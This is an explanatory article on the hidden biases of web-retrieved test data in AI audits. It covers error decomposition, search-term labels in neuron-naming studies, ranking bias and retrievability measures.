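# Web-retrieved data as ground truth in auditing AI models, and its hidden biases

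## What web-retrieved test data is and how audits use it

An audit of an AI model is a test, often run by people outside the company that built it, meant to support a claim about how the model behaves or what it has learned. The auditor gives the model a set of inputs, compares its outputs with labels or answers that count as correct (the *ground truth*), and reports a score. Auditors often get the inputs and answers from the web, by typing queries into a search engine or running a program that scrapes pages. The material they collect this way is a *web-retrieved set*.

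Some writers use "audit" more narrowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, most third-party assessments today lack such access and rely on public information and public products. These assessments are still audits in the broad sense, and the people who run them have the most reason to turn to the web for material. Interest in outside checks is growing. In December 2026, six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

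Auditors use different test sets depending on what they want to learn. A *probe set* shows what a model's internal parts respond to. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) searched Google Images for crosswalks and fed the pictures to an image classifier to see whether a particular neuron activated. An *evaluation set* measures how well a model does a task. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) asked models that can search the web about news from the previous two months. A *red-teaming set* consists of prompts meant to bring out harmful behavior. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and recorded how often language models continued the first half with toxic text.

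Red-teaming sets differ somewhat from other test data. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse these sets, and 20 of them treated the work as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts to find the ones that make a model fail. One good example is enough to show that a failure exists, wherever the example came from. To support a reported failure rate, though, the prompts have to represent some larger population.

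### From query to score

All of these sets are collected in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe their steps in unusual detail, and the crosswalk pictures are a useful contrast because collecting them took so few steps.

First, researchers choose the search queries. LiveNewsBench takes event summaries from Wikipedia's archive of current events and uses a language model (GPT-4.1) to rewrite each one as a query. To study a neuron, Dalal and colleagues searched for the word they suspected it stood for.

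The search engine then returns a ranked list. The auditor sees the order but not the reasons for it or what the engine left out.

The auditor then shortens the list, which is too long to read in full. Dalal and colleagues kept up to 200 of Google's top-ranked images. Zhang and colleagues, who used the Brave search engine, accepted only articles from a list of about 100 news outlets and from a 14-day window that opened three days before the event. They also archived the pages so that later changes to them would not affect the test.

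Filtering removes what is unusable or off topic. The filter for pictures was purely technical and kept JPEG files of at least 224 by 224 pixels. For the news articles, GPT-4.1 judged whether each one was about the event, which left an average of 5.3 articles per event.

Each item then needs a label. Dalal and colleagues used the search term as the label, so any picture returned for the query "cross_walk" counted as a crosswalk. In LiveNewsBench, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, wrote a question and answer from each cluster of articles and then answered the question again from the same articles. LiveNewsBench kept a pair only if the two answers agreed and the model, on another pass, found that the pair met the written guidelines. One of the researchers reviewed the remaining pairs and rejected about 15 percent. A colleague from outside the project reviewed 100 items and rejected 19 percent. Not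 all the rejected items had wrong answers, since an ambiguous question was enough for rejection, but the figures give a rough idea of how many flawed items remain when only the model checks its own work.

Finally the auditor runs the model under test and scores it. In LiveNewsBench GPT-4.1 compares the model's answer with the stored one.

### Three jobs for web data

The crosswalk test used pictures from the web as *inputs* to a network. Gehman and colleagues used sentences from the web in the same way.

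The web can also supply the *correct answers*. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, wanted to know how many answers in old question sets had gone out of date, and for that they needed today's answers. Their program searched Wikipedia through Brave, fell back on Google when Wikipedia had too little, and had a language model extract the answer from the results. Human reviewers of 105 samples found that 89.5 percent of the extracted answers accurately reflected the evidence retrieved. That is a check on the reading, however. If the page itself was wrong, a faithful extraction of its error would pass. (LiveNewsBench relies on the web for questions and answers alike.)

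Auditors can also use the web as a stand-in for a model's training data. Developers seldom disclose in full what they trained a model on, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model has already seen a test question may search for the question online instead. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) calls the internet a "reasonable proxy for pre-training", the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. The paper's tool sends a multiple-choice question and its answer to a search service, then asks a language model whether the results contain the item more or less word for word.

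How well this works depends heavily on the search service. Using GPT-5, the tool agreed with human annotators 71 percent of the time with Google and 54 percent with Brave. It would also have scored 54 percent by marking every question as found. Google's API returned only some of the results that its public search page did, so the tool missed copies that people could find by hand.

Audits of a few models need no stand-in, because the models' training text is public. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts exact copies of sentences in the training corpora of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, using an index that returns results in about thirty milliseconds. These counts are minimums, because the search misses copies that differ by even a curly quotation mark or a moved line break. A web search for the same sentence can miss copies in the same way, and it also leaves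 uncertain whether the page was ever in the training data.

### Why auditors go to the web

The most obvious reasons for using web-retrieved data are cost and scale. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one LiveNewsBench release at about $700 for more than 1,100 question-answer pairs, or a little over 60 cents each. An earlier live benchmark, RealTimeQA, used trivia questions that people had written for news websites and got about ten per release.

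The reason researchers give most prominently for using web-retrieved data is freshness. A model may have memorized a question that has been public for years. Zhang and colleagues point out that leading models answer 62.5 percent of SimpleQA and 82.9 percent of TriviaQA, two popular question sets, without internet access, so a good score on either is weak evidence of how well a model searches. Questions based on news from after the model's training cutoff avoid this problem. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) lists four benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, ForecastBench and FutureX) that crawl recent web data and update every week or month for this purpose. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes another, AntiLeakBench, which builds its questions from updated real-world knowledge on the internet.

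Web-retrieved data also lets auditors test a model without relying on its developer for data, since anyone can search the web without asking permission. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", and an auditor who uses the developer's own data is still relying on the developer. But web data is independent only of the developer. The model learned from the same web, and its training data may have included the test items.

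### What the score estimates

Auditors almost always use test items to draw conclusions about a *target population* of inputs or facts, such as photographs of crosswalks in general or the requests that users actually make. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, treating the items in each as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. In 12.3 percent of the benchmarks, researchers took items solely from whatever dataset was at hand, and in another 27.0 percent they did so in part. Only 7.0 percent relied purely on random sampling.

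The gap between sample and population can be written down. Let $p(x)$ be the share of item $x$ in the target population, and let $f(x)$ be the score the model earns on $x$ when the item is new to it and the marking is correct (1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the simplest case). The audit wants the average

$$A=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) defines its target as a mean over a finite population in which every unit counts equally.

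Retrieval delivers items in other proportions. Call these $q(x)$: the distribution that the query, the engine, the cut and the filters produce between them. If the items were new to the model and every label were right, the audit would get the average of $f(x)$ over $q(x)$ instead of over $p(x)$. In practice the score can go wrong as well. Let $g(x)$ be the correctly marked score in the actual test, where the model may have met the item before, and $h(x)$ the score that the auditor records using the labels at hand. The audit reports an estimate of $B=\sum_x q(x)\,h(x)$, and its error splits into three parts:

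$$B-A=\underbrace{\sum_x [q(x)-p(x)]\,f(x)}_{\text{wrong sample}}+\underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\,[g(x)-f(x)]}_{\text{item not independent of the model}}+\underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\,[h(x)-g(x)]}_{\text{wrong label}}$$

The *wrong sample* term is zero if the model performs equally well on all items, even if the retrieved sample is skewed. It grows when the search engine returns too many items that are unusually easy or hard for the model. The *wrong label* term covers pictures that don't match their labels and stored answers that are false. An item is *not independent of the model* if it or a close copy was in the training data, or if a model with web access finds the answer during the test.

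A hypothetical example shows how these errors combine. Suppose half the target population is easy and half hard, and the model scores 0.9 on the easy items and 0.5 on the hard ones, so its true average is 0.70. The search engine returns easy items more often, so they make up 90 percent of the retrieved set, which raises the average to 0.86. Half of the retrieved hard items were in the model's training data, and it gets all of those right, which raises the average to 0.885. One label in ten is wrong, and because the questions are yes-or-no, each wrong label causes a right answer to be marked wrong or a wrong answer to be marked right. This lowers the recorded score to 0.81, which is still 0.11 too high. Because the label errors partly cancel the others, an auditor who corrected only the labels would get 0.885, which is further from the true average.

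Collecting more items does not help. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so going from 100 items to 10,000 narrows the usual 95 percent interval in this example from about 0.08 on either side to 0.008. The interval stays centered on 0.81. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) calls this the precision trap and gives the probability that such an interval contains the true value:

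$$\Phi(1.96-r)-\Phi(-1.96-r),\qquad r=\sqrt{N}\,b/\sigma,$$

where $b$ is the fixed error, $\sigma$ the spread of individual scores, $N$ the number of items and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For the invented audit the probability is about 72 percent with 25 items, 22 percent with 100, and practically nil with 1,000. In the paper's own application, where a language model labeled postings, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 10 percent of the time at 10,000 postings.

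A biased sample causes the same problem even when every label is correct. Kawano and colleagues took a dataset in which users had rated chatbot responses and drew samples that picked rejected responses at about twice the rate of others. The correlation between a response's rating and its chance of being in the sample was only 0.029, but the error persisted as the samples grew, and the intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have. They cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's warning that larger biased samples make people more confident in wrong conclusions.

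*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variance of a score among the stages that produce it. On 141 safety items, a panel of three AI judges contributed 43.8 percent of the variance and the wording of the prompts less than 0.5 percent. This breakdown helps an auditor decide where to spend money, but it doesn't show whether the judges are correct, which the framework leaves to external ground truth. If that ground truth also came from a search engine, the engine's errors carry over into the check.

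Survey statisticians can correct an unbalanced sample by weighting each item by one divided by its probability of selection, provided they know those probabilities. Gehman and colleagues deliberately took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, because toxic text is rare online and a simple random sample would have included little of it. Their $q$ is far from their $p$, but anyone who knows how common each band is in the source text can reweight the results to correct for this. Search engines don't publish selection probabilities, and a picture ranked below the cutoff of 200 had no chance of selection, so no weighting can account for it.

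## Treating the search term as the label

When the search term serves as the label, as it did for the crosswalk pictures above, nobody has to look at the pictures to label them. This works if the pictures returned for "crosswalk" show crosswalks and the pictures returned for other words do not. Either condition can fail, and a test that compares crosswalk pictures with all other pictures depends on both.

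Dalal and colleagues collected those pictures to test the names they had given to the neurons of an image classifier. Their work is useful for examining the assumption because they published figures for every neuron that responded to anything, including those whose names failed the test.

### How a neuron gets its name

The classifier is a neural network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and street. The photographs come from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 images in which people have marked the objects. The layer just before the network's output has 64 neurons, each producing a number, called its activation, for every photograph.

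To find candidate names for each neuron, the researchers ran 1,370 ADE20K photographs through the network. They put the photographs that produced at least 80 percent of the neuron's highest activation in one group and those that produced at most 20 percent in another. Concept Induction, a logic-based method, then used the objects marked in the photographs to search about two million Wikipedia-derived categories for the one that best separated the two groups. For neuron 1, the result was "cross_walk".

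Each of these names sorted at least 96 percent of the ADE20K photographs correctly, and "fire_hydrant", the name for neuron 20, sorted 99 percent. So the researchers tested the names on new pictures from Google Images (233 for "cross_walk", although their stated limit was 200). They used 80 percent of the pictures first and held out the rest. A name counted as confirmed if at least 80 percent of its own pictures, the *target images*, activated the neuron. "Fire_hydrant" failed, at 5.7 percent. "Cross_walk" passed, because 165 of its 186 target images (88.7 percent) activated neuron 1. Of the pictures retrieved for all the other names, 28.9 percent also activated that neuron.

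Confirmed names were then tested on the held-out pictures with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the activations from target images and all other images together and checks whether the target images rank higher than expected by chance. Of the 47 held-out crosswalk pictures, 43 activated neuron 1. Their median activation was 4.13, against zero for the other pictures, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001). Twenty neurons had confirmed names, and 19 of those names, all except "building", passed the test.

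The meaning of "activates" in these figures is not entirely clear. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, sets the threshold at 80 percent of the neuron's maximum, or 8.72 for neuron 1. But if 43 of 47 pictures had reached 8.72, their median could not have been 4.13. A follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), lists nearly the same percentages as the share of pictures with any activation above zero, which fits the averages. So the threshold was probably low, with a picture counting as a hit if the neuron responded to it at all.

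The confirmation rule also does not account for how often a neuron responds to other images. "Central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway) passed for neuron 43 because 95.5 percent of target images activated it, but so did 85.0 percent of other images. "Fire_escape" failed for neuron 23 because 61.1 percent of target images activated it, though only 18.3 percent of other images did. An activation of neuron 23 is therefore better evidence of what a picture shows than an activation of neuron 43.

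### Watches, signs and drawings

*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), the first account of the method, reports that a search for "edifice" returned a model of watch with that name, and "base" returned everything from bed frames to military bases. The researchers removed duplicates by hand but otherwise kept the results as they were. "Edifice, skyscraper" later became a confirmed name, at 92.1 percent. By then they required results to match both words, which probably excluded most of the watches.

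Dalal and colleagues show a few of the target crosswalk images that failed to activate neuron 1. One is mostly sky, with only a sign to indicate a crosswalk. Most of the others, they remark, are computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K. In terms of the error formula above, the picture of the sign is mislabeled, while a computer-generated crosswalk is correctly labeled but belongs to the wrong sample if the claim is about photographs. The percentage counts both kinds of image together with any real crosswalks that the neuron missed.

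A made-up example shows how far drawings alone can move the result. Suppose a neuron responds to 95 percent of crosswalk photographs and 30 percent of crosswalk drawings. If a share $d$ of the search results are drawings, the neuron will respond, on average, to this share of the target images:

$$0.95\,(1-d)+0.30\,d \;=\; 0.95-0.65\,d$$

If 15 percent of the pictures are drawings, the score is 85 percent and the rule confirms the name. Raising the share of drawings to 25 percent lowers the score to 79 percent, and the rule rejects the name. The result changes when the share of drawings reaches 23 percent. The neuron is the same throughout, and only the mix of pictures near the top of Google's results has changed.

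Inferring a neuron's behavior from its score is no easier. The 88.7 percent for neuron 1 could mean that it responds to 88.7 percent of crosswalk photographs. It could equally mean that it responds to 95 percent of them and about one search result in ten was a drawing. Or one result in ten may have had no crosswalk, and the neuron responded to those pictures about as often as it does to pictures in general. Someone has to look at the pictures to tell which explanation is right.

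Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) have since applied the method to a different network and a different collection of scene photographs, SUN2012, in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They kept the Google Images search (now up to 100 pictures per name), the 80 percent rule and the held-out fifth. They confirmed names for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which also passed the Mann-Whitney test, and concluded that the method transfers. It does transfer to new photographs and a new network, but the result is no evidence about the search step because they checked the names in the same way.

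Many of those names passed narrowly. The first test used 80 pictures for nearly every name, and four names ("snow, mountain", "skyscraper, river_water", "shell" and "bed, pillow") passed with 64 hits. One more drawing in place of a photograph could have made any of them fail. "Crosswalk" passed with 65. On the 20 held-out pictures, five of the 32 confirmed names scored below 80 percent, though with so few pictures some of those low scores are bound to be due to chance.

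When the group repeated the whole procedure for a later paper, *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026), only 25 neurons reached 80 percent. They attributed the difference to retraining the network. Because so many names were close to the 80 percent threshold, a slightly different batch of pictures could also have contributed.

That later paper also has the best evidence that a picture's origin matters when its content stays the same. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a counterpart to each of a set of SUN2012 photographs. They compared activations for neurons whose names matched something in the photograph, leaving out pairs in which either activation was zero. The photograph produced the higher activation in 66 percent of pairs when the generator worked from a list of objects, and in 74 percent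 when it started from the photograph itself. For pairs picked because the photograph had activated the neuron strongly, the figures were 96 and 92 percent. Those two figures are inflated, because even a second real photograph of the same scene would usually produce a lower activation than one picked for its high value. However, the prompts asked for realistic images, and a network trained only on photographs would presumably have more trouble with cartoons and diagrams.

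### A crosswalk or a street

Even if every picture returned for "cross_walk" showed a crosswalk, neuron 1's label would not be justified, because nearly every photograph of a crosswalk also shows a street. The comparison pictures came from searches for the other neurons' names, such as "toothbrush, pipage", "saucepan, dishrack" and "casserole". A neuron that responds to streets in general would easily pass a test against those pictures.

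The data in Dalal and colleagues support this reading. They also had GPT-4 propose names from the same ADE20K photographs, and for neuron 1 it proposed "Street Scene". Of the pictures Google returned for that phrase, 92.1 percent activated the neuron, slightly more than for "cross_walk", and the held-out pictures again gave a decisive Mann-Whitney result. Neuron 3 had three confirmed names, and searches for all three bring up pictures of bedrooms: "night_table" from Concept Induction (90.4 percent), "dresser" from a tool called CLIP-Dissect (95.3 percent) and "Bedroom" from GPT-4 (97.6 percent).

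Photographs of streets without crosswalks would show whether a neuron responds to crosswalks or to streets in general. The comparison set probably held some, since it included pictures retrieved for "road, car" and "central_reservation". In the 2023 version, Dalal and colleagues show pictures from these searches that activated neuron 1, and they conjecture that it was responding to other parts of the road. They may be right, but the search terms can't confirm it, because a picture retrieved for "road, car" can easily contain a crosswalk, in which case the neuron was correct and the label was wrong.

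In the follow-up paper, Dalal and colleagues concede that the original test measured only *recall*, the share of crosswalk pictures that activate the neuron, and not *precision*, the share of activations that come from crosswalk pictures. To address this, they calculate an "error margin" for each name. Of the pictures retrieved for other words, 12.4 percent activated neuron 62, "buffet", above 20 percent of its maximum. They infer that when the neuron responds that strongly, a buffet is present, with an error rate of at most about 12.4 percent.

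This mixes up two probabilities. The 12.4 percent is the chance of a response when there is no buffet, while the user wants to know the chance that there is no buffet when the neuron responds. That depends on how common buffets are. If a share $\pi$ of pictures show one, and the neuron responds to a share $t$ of pictures with a buffet and a share $u$ of pictures without, then the share of responses that are wrong is

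$$\frac{u\,(1-\pi)}{u\,(1-\pi)+t\,\pi}.$$

If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, then with $u=0.124$ and $t=0.836$, about 94 percent of the neuron's responses are wrong. This is the highest possible value of $t$, because it is the share of buffet pictures that activated the neuron at all. A search for "buffet" can't be used to estimate $\pi$, the share of pictures that show a buffet, because the search is designed to return pictures of buffets.

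### Other pictures, other names

Curated pictures do not make the names stable either. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, took one scene classifier and applied the same naming methods to it with two probe sets, 19,733 pictures from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal, another annotated collection. One of the methods, Network Dissection, compares the places in a picture where a neuron responds with the places where people have marked objects. The researchers named 123 neurons this way, and 60 of them got very different names from the two sets. Neuron 239 came out as "pool-table" on ADE20K and "horse" on Pascal. (Pairs such as "autobus" and "bus" counted as agreement.)

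Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so neuron 239 could respond to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that the score for the other set's name was usually below the cutoff for a strong response.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same instability in concept vectors. A concept vector is a direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with a certain object from pictures without it. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers computed one vector from ADE20K and one from Pascal, then measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.078. Similarity could be low even when both vectors worked fairly well on their own datasets. The two vectors for "box" scored 83.0 and 80.1, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but their similarity was 0.086. The researchers suspect that the cause is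 the different mix of pictures in each dataset. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0 percent of Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of ADE20K pictures.

People assembled and annotated both ADE20K and Pascal, so the result is about the choice of probe set in general and would apply even to an auditor who never used a search engine. Searching makes the problem harder mainly because the auditor doesn't know the mix of images it returns, whereas the annotations in ADE20K and Pascal at least make it possible to count how many images contain dogs.

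The paper recommends choosing a probe set that resembles the model's training data. For neuron 1, that would mean using street photographs like those in ADE20K and excluding the computer-generated pictures. In the first account of the Concept Induction method, Dalal and colleagues instead chose Google Images because they wanted the system to handle any random picture from the web. Both aims are sensible, but they have different target populations, and the label "crosswalk" could be accurate for a neuron in one population and not in the other.

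The same thing happens with text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed sentences from four sources to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the ten from each source that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one source would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

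Across the four sources, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They agreed that there was a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences from neurons, against 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They agreed just as often on top sentences for *random combinations* of neurons (27 of 33), so their agreement isn't good evidence that individual neurons have meanings. The researchers also checked whether single words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs they tested within any one source, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. So a few directions carry the same meaning in all four sources, but an auditor with one source can't pick them out. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

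One reply is to use a mixed probe set. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text datasets, and studies only neurons that promote one particular next word. Its prompt sets come from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

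More recent work treats the problem mathematically. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a neuron's score on a probe set can be from its true score. Their framework also covers linear probes and the features that sparse autoencoders extract, both of which researchers use to interpret language models, although the experiments are on vision models. For recall with $n$ target images, the measured value is within

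$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 186 pictures and 95 percent confidence this is 10 percentage points. On this (cautious) bound, 88.7 percent isn't safely above 80, even if every label is right.

The formula assumes that the pictures are independent random draws from the population of interest, but the first results of a search are not. Yan and colleagues also propose a stability check in which the auditor repeatedly resamples the probe set, names the neuron again each time and reports all the plausible names. This shows how much a name depends on a few individual pictures. It can't show what would happen with kinds of pictures that the set lacks, and if 15 percent of the set are drawings, about 15 percent of a typical resample will be drawings too.

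### Held-out pictures from the same search

Dalal and colleagues did, to some extent, test on new data. The names came from ADE20K photographs and were chosen without the Google pictures. "Fire_hydrant" looked almost perfect on ADE20K but did very poorly on the Google pictures, and a real test should be able to reveal that kind of failure.

The held-out fifth helps catch names that just cleared 80 percent by luck, because their scores tend to fall on fresh pictures. "Building" fell from 89.0 percent to 81.0, and "open_fireplace, coffee_table" from 88.5 to 80.7. But the held-out pictures came from the same search as the rest, so they contain about the same share of drawings, signs and watches. In the made-up example both parts would score around 85 percent, and they would agree just as well if the share of drawings were 5 percent or 20. For neuron 1 the two parts scored 88.7 and 91.5 percent,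 which shows only that another handful of pictures from the same results would give a similar score.

The group's newest work no longer uses web pictures for this step. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) used five collections of farm images to look for links between neurons and measurable properties such as edges and texture. They tested 48,013 links on held-out images from the same collections and confirmed 27.4 percent. They call this independent validation, and it does remove the search term as a label, since a program measures texture directly from the picture. But the test images still share each collection's peculiarities, and Dalal et al. note that explanations of this kind can depend on the probe set.

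### What relabeling by people would fix

In the 2024 follow-up, people supplied the labels. Dalal and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tick which of 33 names applied to each of 1,050 random ADE20K photographs. ADE20K already comes with object labels, but they had found these too incomplete. They split the photographs into 35 batches and paid five people $5 each, which comes to about $875 if that means five people per batch.

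The false-alarm rates changed greatly, in both directions. The pair of neurons named "road" responded to 44.6 percent of Google pictures retrieved for other words, but to only 8.5 percent of the photographs that people had marked as having no road. Many of those Google pictures probably did show roads. For "cross_walk", the share of other pictures that activated neuron 1 above 40 percent of its maximum rose from 1.5 percent on Google to 9.8 percent on ADE20K, probably because ADE20K has many streets without crosswalks, while much of the Google set was kitchenware and bathroom fittings.

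The paper concludes that the error margins from Google hold or improve on ADE20K. At the 40 percent level, however, its own figures are worse on ADE20K for 15 of the 33 names. The paper still lists one of these, "cross_walk", among the statistically confirmed results at that level.

This comparison changed the pictures along with the labels, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to labeling. To find out, human annotators would have to relabel the Google pictures. They would remove the watches and lone signs from the target images and find the crosswalks among the pictures retrieved for "road, car". If they also noted which pictures were drawings, the auditor could report 95 percent for photographs and 30 percent for drawings, instead of a single score that depends on the mix.

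After relabeling, the auditor would still have to decide how much the drawings should count, which depends on the target population. If the searches returned too few street photographs without crosswalks, relabeling would not add more. The photographs would also still be ones Google had ranked near the top, which may show crosswalks that are larger, cleaner and better lit than most.

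## Ranking bias and what reaches the test set

*Ranking bias* is the difference between what a search engine places first and the target population. It is one of the main reasons that $q(x)$ differs from $p(x)$ in the error formula above. Human annotators can correct the label on a picture, but they never see the pictures that ranked below the cutoff.

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, collected Google's top 100 pictures for dozens of occupations in July 2013. For "CEO", women made up 11 percent of the results, while 27 percent of US chief executives were women, according to Langston (2015). That gap of 16 points could have arisen in two places. Let $w$ be the share of women among all the pictures of CEOs on the web. Then

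$$\underbrace{0.11-0.27}_{\text{ranking bias}}=\underbrace{(0.11-w)}_{\text{added by the ordering}}+\underbrace{(w-0.27)}_{\text{already on the web}}$$

Nobody knows $w$, but if it was 15 percent, the ordering added 4 points to the gap and the other 12 came from the web itself. Kay and colleagues point out that an engine whose ranking favored neither sex would still reproduce any skew in the pages it indexes.

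Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation metrics for measuring bias in search engine results*, draw the same distinction between a biased algorithm and a biased collection. They studied news results for 57 controversial topics on Google and Bing and found that both engines leaned toward one political ideology. They could not determine how much of this came from the ranking, because labeling the full list of indexed articles would have cost too much, so they compared the top ten results with an even split of viewpoints. An even split is a reasonable standard for fairness in news, but not for an audit whose target population is 27 percent women.

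An auditor needs only the total gap to correct a score. The next step depends on how much of that gap comes from the search ranking and how much from the web itself, since a different engine or a deeper cutoff may help with bias in the ranking but will do little about bias in the web's content.

The choice of queries is a separate source of error. An auditor who searches for "CEO" but not for "managing director" narrows the sample before the search engine ranks any results.

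### Measuring how often a page comes up

Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, proposed measuring how easy a search system makes it to reach each document. They took the idea from transportation planning, as they explain in *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, a companion paper. Planners ask how many jobs someone can reach from a given neighborhood, and the two researchers ask how many searches lead to a given document. The retrievability of document $d$ is

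$$r(d)=\sum_{q} o_q\, f(k_{dq},c)$$

where $o_q$ is the weight of query $q$ (for instance, how often people type it), $k_{dq}$ is the document's rank for that query, and $c$ is the cutoff. The function $f$ equals 1 if the document ranks at $c$ or better and 0 otherwise. Another version replaces the sharp cutoff with $1/k_{dq}^{\beta}$, so that a document counts for less the further down it appears.

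Suppose a collection has four pages, A to D, and people look only at the top two results.

| Query | Share of searches | Top two results |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 0.6 | A, B |
| pedestrian crossing | 0.3 | A, C |
| zebra crossing | 0.1 | A, B |

Page A scores 1.0, B 0.7, C 0.3 and D 0. If an auditor draws test items through these queries and keeps repeats, $q(x)$ in the error formula is each page's score divided by the total of 2.0. Page A then makes up half of the test set, and D is missing.

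The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, summarizes how uneven the scores are. With the $N$ documents sorted from the lowest score to the highest, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2i-N-1)\,r(d_i)}{N\sum_{j=1}^{N}r(d_j)}$$

For the four pages, the numerator is $-3(0)-1(0.3)+1(0.7)+3(1.0)=3.4$ and the denominator is $4\times2.0=8$, so $G=0.425$. $G$ would be 0 if all pages had equal scores and $(N-1)/N$ if one page had the entire score, which is 0.75 for four pages and close to 1 for a large collection.

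Some documents in a real collection can be far easier to retrieve than others. Researchers tested the Dutch national library's archive of 102 million newspaper items with queries from the library's search logs, and one of them describes the results on the blog of codecentric, a consultancy. With a common ranking formula called BM25, the Gini coefficient was 0.97 for the top 10 results, 0.89 for the top 100 and still high, at 0.76, for the top 1,000. BM25 also retrieved articles of medium length more easily than very short or very long ones, whatever their subject.

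These values depend on the queries as well as the engine. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, varied the queries while keeping BM25 fixed. For 528,155 news articles, the coefficient ranged from 0.31 with one set of artificial queries to 0.60 with real queries typed into AOL in 2006. Real queries gave the highest value in all three collections they tested. Individual documents' scores under real and artificial queries were also only weakly correlated, at 0.31 or less. An auditor who makes up plausible queries will therefore probably underestimate how unevenly real searches retrieve documents from the collection, and may be wrong about which documents are hard to find.

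A high coefficient is not a fault in itself. Azzopardi and Vinay note that the easiest pages to reach might be the front pages of websites, which is useful, or spam. The coefficient doesn't measure whether the model does better on the pages that come up often than on the others, which is what matters for an audit.

### Popularity, location and filters

Outsiders can't compute retrievability for the whole web, because that would require a list of every page. They can still measure what the top results have in common and how much they change with the circumstances of the search.

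One thing they have in common is popularity. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. The 1,000 most popular websites supplied 37.8 percent of ordinary first-page results. For 52.7 percent of queries, the very first result came from one of those sites. An auditor who keeps only the top result therefore gets a test set that leans even more toward large, well-known sites than one built from the whole first page. (Pages that their owners have written to rank well are a problem of their own.)

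Grossman and colleagues also reran smaller samples of queries under different conditions. They compared the lists of results using rank-biased overlap, which ranges from 0 (no shared results) to 1 (identical lists) and gives more weight to the top ranks.

| Difference between the two searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| City (Austin or Newark) | 0.84 |
| Device (phone or desktop) | 0.79 |
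| City and device | 0.77 |
| Small change of wording, same meaning | 0.74 |
| Search engine (Google or Bing) | 0.14 |

Two identical searches run at the same moment return somewhat different results. Moving the search from Newark to Austin adds little to that difference. Adding a question mark or writing "U.S." for "United States" matters more, and the choice of search engine matters far more than any of these. An auditor who reports the city and date but treats Google and Bing as interchangeable therefore misses the largest source of variation.

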